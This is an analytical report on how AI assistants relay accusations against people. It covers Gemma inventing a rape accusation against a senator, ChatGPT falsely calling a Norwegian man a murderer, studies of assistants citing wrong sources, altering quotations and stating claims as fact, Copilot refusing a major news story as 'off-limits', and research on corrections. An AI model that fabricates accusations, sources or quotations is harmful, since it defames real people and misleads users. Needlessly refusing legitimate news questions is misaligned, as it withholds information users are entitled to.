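On October 30, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models that Google offers to developers. Someone had asked Gemma whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape. According to the answer, a state trooper had accused her during a 1987 campaign for the state senate of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs for her, and their relationship had involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn wrote that there had been no such accusation and that she hadn't run that year. The links in the answer led to error pages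 and unrelated articles. She rejected the word "hallucination" and called the answer defamation.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. It said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers through its API. Students and hobbyists who had used the website lost easy access to Gemma, even for uses unrelated to facts about people. The withdrawal also didn't correct the model, so anyone who had already downloaded it could still ask the same question and might get the same answer.

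Gemma was asked only whether an accusation existed, so it could have truthfully answered "I know of none." The trooper's accusation was invented, so a rule that permits attributed accusations doesn't permit Gemma's answer. But the word "accused" makes an invented accusation look like a carefully relayed one. To catch such answers, a developer needs to check that the accuser and the accusation exist before the assistant reports either, which is a much more precise remedy than removing the model from one website.

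### Complaints under European data-protection law

European law also lets people object to false answers without proving defamation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep the personal data they process accurate and, where necessary, up to date. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data-protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that blocking answers to prompts containing the person's name would also block all other information about them.

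The second complaint from noyb was about a false accusation of murder, which is more harmful than a wrong birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely said that he had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false claims easier to believe. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data-protection authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust its model.

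By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. The group argued that this was not enough, because the false information might remain in the model even if users no longer saw it. Holmen's reputation depends far more on what ChatGPT tells other people than on what its model might contain. He still has reason to want the information deleted, because a version of the assistant without search could produce the story again.

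The complainants asked for correction, but OpenAI's reply to the first complaint shows that a right to accuracy can easily lead to a block on someone's name instead. A block may be an acceptable stopgap when an assistant has invented a murder, especially if the person is unknown and the public loses almost nothing. It would be a bad outcome for the clerk. Under the GDPR, whether data is accurate depends on the purpose for which an organization uses it. If the purpose is to tell voters what their governor has alleged, "The governor said that the clerk took bribes" is accurate, and the duty to keep data up to date is a reason to add the inquiry's finding.

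## How accurately assistants attribute claims, and what readers remember

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their assistants report the governor's accusation if they attribute it to the governor. That protects the clerk only if the assistant credits the right person and finds the inquiry's result, and if users notice and remember both. Journalists and computer scientists have tested how well assistants perform these tasks. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied what readers notice and remember, mostly using headlines and short news stories.

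### Where an attribution can go wrong

When a user asks what the governor said about the clerk, an assistant with web access usually turns the question into one or more searches, selects passages from the pages it finds, and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes a new text, which may also draw on its training, and the assistant adds links. The answer can be wrong in several ways.

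| Error | What the assistant writes about the clerk |
|---|---|
| Wrong source | "The mayor said that the clerk took bribes," or the right speaker with a link to an unrelated article |
| Altered quotation | The governor called the clerk "a crook," when the governor's words were "took bribes" |
| Lost attribution | "The clerk took bribes." |
| Missing status note | "The governor said that the clerk took bribes," with nothing about the inquiry |
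| Outdated status | "A state inquiry is looking into the charge," months after the inquiry ended |

Testers outside the companies see only the finished answer, so they usually have to infer which step went wrong.

### Wrong sources

The largest test by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a significant sourcing problem in 31%, meaning that the answer gave no source, cited a page that didn't support the claim, or attributed the claim in a way nobody could verify.

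Gemini accounted for much of this. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 54% of its answers, Gemini named an outlet as its source, with phrases such as "according to CBC News," but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. Google's overview credited James Keene's supposed life sentence to Wikipedia in much the same way.

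The test may have encouraged the habit. Every question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible," and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini named the requested outlet without using its reporting. But real users make similar requests. If someone asks what a particular newspaper reported about the clerk, the assistant may likewise attach that newspaper's name to a claim it found elsewhere.

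*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a narrower test that the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, ran in February 2025. The center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages.

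Those excerpts were easy to trace with Google, which returned the original article among the first three results. The tools also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles but signaled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use an assistant this way. Its result matters most for a user who has seen a quotation from the governor on social media and wants to know where it came from.

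Both tests are now out of date as measures of particular products. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o and Gemini when it ran on 2.5 Flash, and newer models have replaced both. More recently, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google displayed an AI overview for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the pages Google cited.

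The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for the remaining 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. The unsupported share was lower on political topics, at about 6%. The true rates may be lower because the researchers could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%.

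The failure rates of 31% and 11% don't show how much assistants improved, because the broadcasters graded whole answers, which one bad claim could make fail, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims. Xu and colleagues found that only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim.

They also found that the quality of the cited pages had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so a link to a respected newspaper doesn't show that the newspaper made the claim. Mismatches probably occur because the model writes each sentence from several passages at once, or partly from memory, and nothing ensures that any one page contains the result.

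Their method probably misses some attribution errors. They instructed the software to extract facts about the world and leave out statements about the source itself. It would have checked whether a cited page mentioned Keene's life sentence, but probably not whether that page was from Wikipedia.

### Altered quotations

Of the 1,053 answers in the broadcasters' test that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

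Some quotations did not appear on the cited page or anywhere else. In other cases the assistant had reworded a real quotation. The head of a British trade union had complained of "savage pay cuts," but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions." ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war." According to the Canadian broadcaster that checked the answer, he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," and several news outlets had summarized his remark as "stupid trade war."

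A language model normally writes a quotation the way it writes everything else, by predicting likely next words. If most articles about the governor use "kickbacks," the model may put that word in the quotation even though the union leader said "bribes." The altered quotation would probably pass the test from *Masson*, because its meaning barely changed, but readers would still be wrong about her words.

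An assistant can also quote a remark exactly but name the wrong speaker. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky of Ukraine with a remark by his economy minister, although the cited article named her. Such mistakes are likely when an article quotes several people, and an article about the clerk would probably quote the governor, the clerk and an investigator. Software can check a quotation's wording by searching the retrieved page, but checking who said it requires some interpretation of the text.

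### Lost attribution

The broadcasters found that 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. When asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was matching its trading partners' tariffs. That was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected, but Copilot stated it as fact. An assistant that made the same error about the clerk would be stating the governor's accusation as fact.

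Summarizing makes this error more likely. "The governor said that" seems to add little, so a model that shortens a text may cut it first. Retrieval can also separate a claim from its speaker. A news article may name the governor in its first paragraph and say in its tenth that the money came from road contractors. If the assistant retrieves only the tenth paragraph, nothing in that text identifies this as the governor's allegation.

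Assistants sometimes attribute a claim to the news outlet that reported it instead of the person who made it. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported what critics said. Writing "According to the *Daily News*, the clerk took bribes" may hurt the clerk more than writing "The governor said that the clerk took bribes," because many readers will trust a newspaper over a politician with a grudge.

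This error seems to have become less common. The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, and within about six months the share of answers in its part of the data that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The questions and methods changed slightly between the rounds, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Separating what someone believes from what is true

An assistant can report the governor's accusation properly only if its model can distinguish "the governor believes this" from "this is true." *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests that ability with 13,000 questions. In one task, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a false statement, then asks the model whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, since the user just said so. Models often answered no, apparently because the statement was false.

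The models did better when the belief was someone else's. In the 2024 version of the study, their accuracy was 80.7% on third-person beliefs and 54.4% on first-person ones. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models averaged about 95% on other people's false beliefs.

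Those results are fairly reassuring for relayed claims, because "The governor said that the clerk took bribes" reports what a third person said. Unexpectedly, the models' typical mistake was to correct the false belief when the user had only asked whether somebody held it, not to adopt the belief themselves. An assistant with this fault might answer "Did the governor accuse the clerk?" with "No, an inquiry found no evidence," which wrongly denies that the governor made the accusation.

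The test used short questions about the verb "believe," with no web pages to summarize. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) extends it to 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. A developer who tells an assistant to check every claim may make it worse at reporting what someone claimed.

### Missing and outdated status notes

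An assistant can attribute the accusation perfectly and still miss the inquiry that ended weeks later. A search for the governor's name and "clerk bribes" will probably return many stories from the day of the interview, few or none of which mention the inquiry. To find the inquiry's outcome, the assistant has to run a second search that the user didn't ask for.

Even when the assistant finds the context, a short answer may leave it out. In the broadcasters' test, 14% of answers had significant problems with missing context. Copilot had the highest rate, 23%, and the Swedish evaluators thought this was because it gave the shortest answers.

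Assistants can also misreport a claim's status when they find nothing about it. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. An assistant that searches for evidence against the clerk and finds none should say that its search found nothing, because "there is no evidence" sounds like the result of an investigation.

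NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated them 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. The EBU and BBC note that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. The share of responses that refuted the claim must therefore also have risen, from about 51% to 65%, so the rise in repeated claims alone overstates any decline in quality. Web search led the chatbots to answer prompts they would previously have declined, and some of those answers were wrong.

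The scores also vary widely. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20% for July 2025, a month before the 35% rate. Euronews (2025) reports that the August rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40%. Each chatbot answers only three prompts about each of ten claims, so one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. One of the three prompts imitates a person who wants help spreading the claim, so it doesn't test how a chatbot would answer a curious voter. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, when the chatbots included ChatGPT-5.2.

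NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a refutation only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The summaries at the top of search pages did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more than half the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

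One of the failures combined a fabricated attribution with a warning that the claim was unconfirmed. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the claim to a report in *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, but it didn't question the attribution to *Le Point*, which gave readers a reason to believe the claim.

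An assistant's accuracy also depends on what other people have published. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. That is the situation in the first hours after the governor's interview, and it may never change in a county clerk's case if no large newspaper covers the inquiry. Published corrections help but don't guarantee a good answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on those claims.

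Outdated answers have a related cause. Old pages often outnumber new ones, and a model may combine passages from different dates even when one has replaced the other. In late May 2025, three weeks after the election of Pope Leo XIV, three of the assistants told some broadcasters that Francis was still pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. The risk for the clerk is greatest just after the inquiry publishes its findings, when nearly every page still describes the charge as under investigation.

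Elections seem especially difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is weaker evidence of whether an assistant would report the governor's words accurately.

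### What an accusation does to people who read it

Even if the assistant gets everything right, the user has still read that the clerk took bribes. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed students headlines about political candidates. The headlines were accusations, questions ("Is Bob Talbert Linked With Mafia?"), denials or neutral statements. Students who read the questions thought almost as badly of the candidates as those who read the accusations. The denials also did some harm, though less. A newspaper's poor reputation weakened the effect of the accusations more than that of the questions.

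These headlines named strangers and gave no evidence either way, so the students had only the headlines to judge by. An unexplained denial may also make readers wonder why anyone needed to deny the claim. A status note that cites a state inquiry gives readers much more information. But the experiments do show that vague answers can be harmful. "Questions have been raised about whether the clerk took bribes" names no accuser and reports no finding, and it may harm the clerk nearly as much as the accusation would.

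Emily Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) tested corrections more directly. Participants read a false and damaging claim about a politician, and some then read an immediate correction. Those who read the correction stopped believing the claim, but they still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim. Thorson calls this remaining dislike a belief echo. An assistant that adds the inquiry's finding may therefore leave its user with an accurate belief about the clerk but a worse opinion of the clerk.

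Relaying an accusation therefore has a cost even when the answer is flawless, so an assistant should have some reason to name the clerk.

### Remembering the claim and forgetting the speaker

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment, which Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published in 1977, students rated plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart, and their ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session. *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), by Dechêne and colleagues, combined 51 studies and found a moderate average effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

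The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Knowing that the source is unreliable only partly prevents this mistake. Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci (1992) had people listen to statements in two voices and told them that one voice spoke only falsehoods. Listeners later rated that voice's statements as truer than statements they had never heard. They could reject a statement if they remembered which voice had said it, but the statement often still felt familiar after they had forgotten the voice.

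Warnings have a similar weakness. Pennycook and colleagues found in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018) that seeing a false headline once made people more likely to think it accurate later, even if it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. The effect was small, and most people still disbelieved most of the headlines.

In what is known as the sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source may persuade few people at first and more of them later, as they forget the source faster than the argument. Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), a review that pooled the available experiments, found that this occurs only when both the message and the reason to distrust it make a strong impression at first. The effect was larger when the reason for distrust came after the message, which bears on whether an assistant should put the accusation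 or the correction first.

The words "the governor said" therefore help the clerk mostly while the user is reading. A month later, the user may remember only something about a clerk and bribes. Repetition adds to the problem. An assistant that restates the accusation in a heading, the body and a closing summary exposes its user to it three times, when one mention would have answered the question.

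Attribution can also make an accusation more believable. In *Processing Political Misinformation* (2017), Briony Swire and colleagues gave Americans true and false statements that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign, sometimes with his name and sometimes without. His Republican supporters believed the statements more when his name was attached, and Democrats believed them less. The governor's supporters will probably treat "the governor said" as a reason to think that the clerk is corrupt. For these readers, the attribution does little to protect the clerk, so the assistant has to rely mainly on the inquiry's finding to do that.

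### Corrections usually work, even when they repeat the claim

The evidence on corrections is more encouraging. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood's *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021) reports on simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading only the false claim made them less accurate by under 0.07 points. Most of the improvements were still detectable more than two weeks later.

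Corrections rarely remove a false belief completely. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read about a warehouse fire and a closet that had contained paint and gas cylinders. They later read that the closet had been empty, but many still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It shrank when the correction offered another cause for the fire, presumably because readers no longer needed the paint and gas to explain it.

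Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the effect of misinformation remaining after a correction was small on average (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had come across it several times, or when the correction arrived late. All three conditions apply when a governor repeats an accusation at rallies for weeks before an inquiry reports. An assistant can't change that, but it can avoid adding to the delay by giving the inquiry's finding in the same answer as the accusation.

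The assistant can also apply the lesson of the warehouse fire by giving the user another explanation for the same facts. If it says only that a state inquiry found no evidence, the user is left wondering why the governor made the charge. If the inquiry explained that the payments in question were ordinary permit fees, the assistant should say so. It should not make up an explanation if the inquiry didn't offer one.

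Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky (2017) found that corrections worked better when they explicitly restated the false claim, perhaps because readers could then see exactly what was wrong. For years, some psychologists had advised against repeating a false claim to correct it, in case repetition made the claim more familiar and so more believable. Later experiments mostly contradict that advice, which would have kept an assistant from stating the governor's accusation at all.

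The remaining worry is that a correction might lead people who had never heard the false claim to believe it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020), with 1,718 participants in three experiments. A week after reading a correction of an unfamiliar false claim, people were no more likely to believe the claim than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. However, Autry and Duarte (2021) found that denying something readers had not heard before could make them rely on it more.

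These results support letting an assistant state the accusation and its refutation together, and they weaken the argument for a ban on repeating the accusation. But most come from studies that measured belief in a claim, so they don't rule out the belief echoes that Thorson found.

### How users read AI answers

An attribution in an AI answer is useful partly because users can check it, but few do. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. The answer itself therefore has to include whatever the user needs to know about the clerk.

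Links can still make an answer more convincing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues let people question a chatbot and attached zero, one or five citations to its answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A wrong link is therefore worse than no link, because it makes the accusation more believable and most users will never check it.

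Citations work better when people have a reason to be careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made people rely on the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong. When the chatbot also provided sources, they relied less on its wrong answers. The participants were trying to get each question right, which may not be true of someone casually reading about local politics.

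Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people news headlines, some of them with ChatGPT's assessment of whether they were true. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them. A vague note such as "this claim could not be verified" may therefore make a false claim more believable. "A state inquiry found no evidence" is harder to misread, because the user learns that somebody looked into the claim.

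Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In a study by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Those conversations lasted several rounds and concerned a belief the participants cared about, so one sentence about an inquiry will probably have less effect.

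The older findings about memory should mostly apply to AI answers, since they depend on how people process statements, whatever the medium. The main differences concern attention and trust. Someone who asks about the governor may read the answer more closely than a headline they scroll past, and they can ask a follow-up question. But an assistant gives the governor's words, the clerk's denial and the inquiry's finding in the same voice, without the layout and bylines that help newspaper readers tell sources apart. BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, say they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Users like these may later remember the bribery charge as something the assistant told them.

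None of these experiments measured what people remember weeks after a chatbot tells them about an accusation and its status. A developer could test this fairly easily by showing one group the governor's accusation alone, a second group the accusation with the inquiry's finding, and a third group neither, using invented names to avoid harming real people. A month later, the developer would ask all three groups who made the accusation, whether it was true, and what they think of the clerk.

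## A rule for relaying accusations, tested on seven requests

News organizations have written standards for reporting accusations that may be false, and a developer could turn most of them into instructions for an assistant. The rule below combines those standards with court decisions on relayed claims and research on what readers remember. It bans false assertions and also requires context, because the ban alone would allow an assistant to report an accusation accurately without any context.

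1. Verify that the speaker made the claim.
2. Name the speaker, the place and the date.
3. Check that the claim is newsworthy and relevant to the user's question.
4. Report the claim no more strongly than the speaker made it.
5. Add a status note and name its source.
6. Include the accused person's reply.
7. Leave out harmful details that serve no purpose.

An assistant that can't verify the claim, or finds it irrelevant to the question, should leave it out and skip the remaining steps.

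### The newsroom standards behind the rule

The Associated Press (AP) tells its journalists to put the attribution in the same sentence as the information. They must repeat the attribution when they add details from the same source, unless the context makes the source perfectly clear. An assistant that followed these rules would not begin with "The governor said" and then describe the bribes as fact two sentences later.

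Reuters' *Standards & Values* forbids journalists to portray allegations as fact or to treat criminal charges as a sign of guilt. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), written with the BBC, applies similar standards to assistants and asks them to convey how certain a statement is. Small changes in wording can change a claim's meaning, as when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience," though its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation." In an accusation, a change of that size could turn "asked for money" into "took money."

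For known falsehoods, many journalists recommend a "truth sandwich," an idea from the linguist George Lakoff. PBS's *Consider Using a 'Truth Sandwich' to Counter Misinformation* describes it as leading with the truth, briefly stating the falsehood, then returning to the truth. The journalism professor Jay Rosen, quoted in Throughline Group's *How to Fight Disinformation With a ‘Truth Sandwich’*, says journalists should mention the false claim only if the public needs to know that someone made it, and otherwise "use silence."

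The sandwich works best when the truth is a matter of record. PBS's example is a 2020 tweet about an adviser to President Trump's campaign who questioned whether Kamala Harris was eligible to be vice president. The reporter could end by stating that Harris was born in the United States. The charge against the clerk is only unproven, so nobody can say anything as definite about it. A standards memo from NPR suits that situation better, because it advises saying so when no evidence supports a claim. An assistant can give the claim and the correction in whichever order answers the question. Lakoff worries that stating the falsehood first may reinforce it, but most experiments on corrections give little reason to avoid repeating a claim.

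The status note also needs careful wording. Easton's *What we fact-check and why* reports that AP's standards chief, John Daniszewski, told staff never to state anything in a fact check that they weren't certain of, and said that a verdict need not be simply true or false. Reuters advises against "refute" because it means "disprove." An assistant that writes "The clerk refuted the charge" has declared the clerk innocent, whereas "denied" only reports what the clerk said.

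AP requires "a real effort to obtain a response" from anyone it portrays negatively. The public radio program Marketplace also tells its audience how and how often it tried to reach the accused person. An assistant usually can't telephone the clerk, so it has to search for a published reply. If it finds none, it should write "I found no public response from the clerk" rather than "The clerk has not responded," because a search can't show that the clerk never responded.

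Assistants sometimes include harmful details that news outlets leave out. AP, for example, has stopped naming suspects in minor crime stories, according to its *Examining AI's impact on journalism*. The EBU reports that ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, although the country's news outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age.

### Two questions about the clerk

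When a user asks what the governor said about the clerk, the answer should start with the governor's words:

> In a television interview on March 3, the governor said that the clerk took bribes. The clerk denies it, and a state inquiry has since found no evidence of bribery.

If the governor also mocked the clerk's divorce in the interview, the assistant can leave that out unless the user wants the full remarks. If the clerk is junior, the assistant can write "a county employee" instead of the clerk's name.

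A user who asks "Did the clerk take bribes?" wants to know about the clerk's conduct, and the governor's word is poor evidence of that. The inquiry's finding should come first:

> A state inquiry into this found no evidence of bribery. The governor made the accusation in a television interview on March 3, and the clerk denies it.

A plain "No" would overstate the inquiry's findings, and "Nobody knows" would leave them out. The answer should still mention the governor, because a user who has heard the accusation can judge it better if they know where it came from.

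### A lawsuit and an unfinished investigation

Suppose a user uploads the road contractor's complaint against the clerk and asks for a summary. An assistant without web access could write:

> In a complaint filed on May 2, a road contractor alleges that the clerk asked for $20,000 to approve a permit. The contractor says that it refused to pay and that the county then rejected the permit. I can't tell from this document whether the clerk has replied or the court has ruled.

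The second sentence repeats the attribution because it adds a new allegation. If the complaint also describes the clerk's drinking, a short summary can omit that detail, since the bribery claim doesn't depend on it. But the clerk's lawyer would need every allegation, including the drinking, to answer them.

Marketplace usually doesn't report on a lawsuit until it has been filed, because people sometimes threaten to sue just to get headlines. If a user uploads a letter that only threatens a lawsuit, the assistant can summarize it but should call it a letter.

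An accusation that officials are still investigating needs a date on its status note. A user who asked about the clerk in early April, before the inquiry reported, could have received this answer:

> On March 3 the governor accused the clerk of taking bribes, which the clerk denies. The governor ordered a state inquiry on March 10. As of April 2, it had not published any findings.

"The clerk is under investigation" would be accurate but could make the charge seem stronger than it is, because readers may assume that officials found grounds for suspicion. The accuser ordered this inquiry, and the answer shows that. Calling the charge "baseless" before anyone had finished investigating it would be the opposite mistake.

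Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. The EBU reports that when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients in a small town, Copilot replied that the topic was "off-limits." NRK considered the case one of Norway's biggest news stories of the past year or more.

### An anonymous post about a private person

An anonymous post with two million views accuses a named schoolteacher of stealing from a charity, and a user asks whether it is true. AP bans its journalists from quoting social media posts when they don't know who wrote them. The rule leads to the same result, because the assistant can't name the speaker, and a large audience doesn't make the claim newsworthy. It could answer:

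> I couldn't find a reliable source for that claim. The post is anonymous, and I found no news report or public record that supports it.

This doesn't repeat the accusation, which the user already knows, and it doesn't clear the teacher either. If another user asks only who the teacher is, the assistant shouldn't mention the post.

A post can also cause events that people need to know about. Reuters similarly lets its journalists report rumors that move financial markets, because readers want to know why prices are changing, but it requires them to try to verify or disprove the rumors. If the school closes after threats, an assistant can tell parents that the threats followed an anonymous accusation against a teacher, without naming the teacher or describing the supposed theft.

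The teacher may also ask about the post, and would need to know exactly what it alleges to respond. The assistant can't confirm who is asking, but it can help with any text the user pastes in, because that doesn't spread the accusation to anyone new.

### An accusation withdrawn after the model's training ended

Suppose the governor withdrew the accusation on September 12, but the model's training data ended in June. If the assistant can search the web, it should find the withdrawal:

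> In a television interview on March 3, the governor accused the clerk of taking bribes. The governor withdrew the accusation on September 12, after a state inquiry found no evidence of bribery.

Without a search tool, it has to put the limit of its knowledge next to the accusation:

> In a television interview on March 3, the governor accused the clerk of taking bribes. A state inquiry later found no evidence. My information ends in June, so I can't check whether the governor has repeated or withdrawn the accusation since then.

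It would be better not to relay accusations against a private person from memory, because a mistake would do more harm than it would to a public figure, and voters would lose less by not hearing the accusation.

Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. The EBU describes how Copilot relied on a 2023 article and wrongly reported that Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, was not yet a member. An assistant should therefore search for later developments, using words such as "withdrew" and "apologized."

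The assistant could also exaggerate the withdrawal. For example, "The governor admitted that the charge was false" would be wrong if the governor had only said, on a lawyer's advice, that the matter was closed.

### A post asserting that the clerk is guilty

After the inquiry has reported, a user asks for a social media post saying the clerk took bribes. A rule about the assistant's own honesty may not prevent this, because the assistant would be writing in the user's voice. But readers would take the post as sincere, and it wouldn't name a source or mention the inquiry.

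The assistant should decline to write the bare accusation and offer something that expresses the user's suspicion without stating it as fact. If the inquiry has not released its records, for example, the post could read:

> The governor says our county clerk took bribes. A state inquiry found no evidence, but it hasn't released the records it examined. Voters should be able to see them.

A user may also have evidence that the inquiry never saw. Someone who writes "I paid the clerk $5,000 in cash" is a witness, and the assistant shouldn't treat the inquiry's finding as proof that they are lying. The assistant could help them write a statement for prosecutors or a journalist that covers only what they saw and did, and warn them that a public post could lead to a defamation suit. If a court later convicts the clerk of bribery, the assistant can write a post saying so.

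### Whether a status note takes sides

The governor's supporters may see any mention of the inquiry as an attack. Journalists have long faced this complaint. The Nation (2025) calls it a "cardinal rule" of political coverage not to appear to take sides, which is hard when leaders make false claims. The BBC put impartiality ahead of accuracy in its latest editorial guidelines, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

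Readers may also object to where the note is placed. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, quotes a reviewer who faulted AP for "trying to guide readers what to think" by putting an editorial build-up before Trump's comments. A truth sandwich also puts the facts before the politician's words, so some readers will find it slanted even when every sentence is accurate. That is another reason to start with the governor's statement when the user asks what the governor said.

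A status note seems compatible with neutrality if it reports a finding and names who made it. "A state inquiry found no evidence" attributes the finding to the inquiry, just as the answer attributes the accusation to the governor, while "the governor's smear" adds the assistant's opinion. If the governor disputes the finding, the assistant can report that too. Reuters doesn't require equal space for every side, so the assistant needn't give a denial the same weight as a completed inquiry.

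Neutrality also requires adding notes consistently. A developer could test this by giving an assistant pairs of invented cases that are identical except that the governor and the clerk have swapped parties. If the assistant mentions the inquiry in 95% of answers about one party's governors but 70% of answers about the other's, it is biased even if each note is true.

### Calling a claim false and calling the speaker a liar

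A false statement is a lie only if the speaker intends to deceive. In January 2017 the NPR correspondent Mary Louise Kelly described statements by President Trump as "false" and "provably untrue" but would not call them lies, because she couldn't know his intent. Hundreds of listeners complained, according to a column by NPR's public editor (NPR, 2017).

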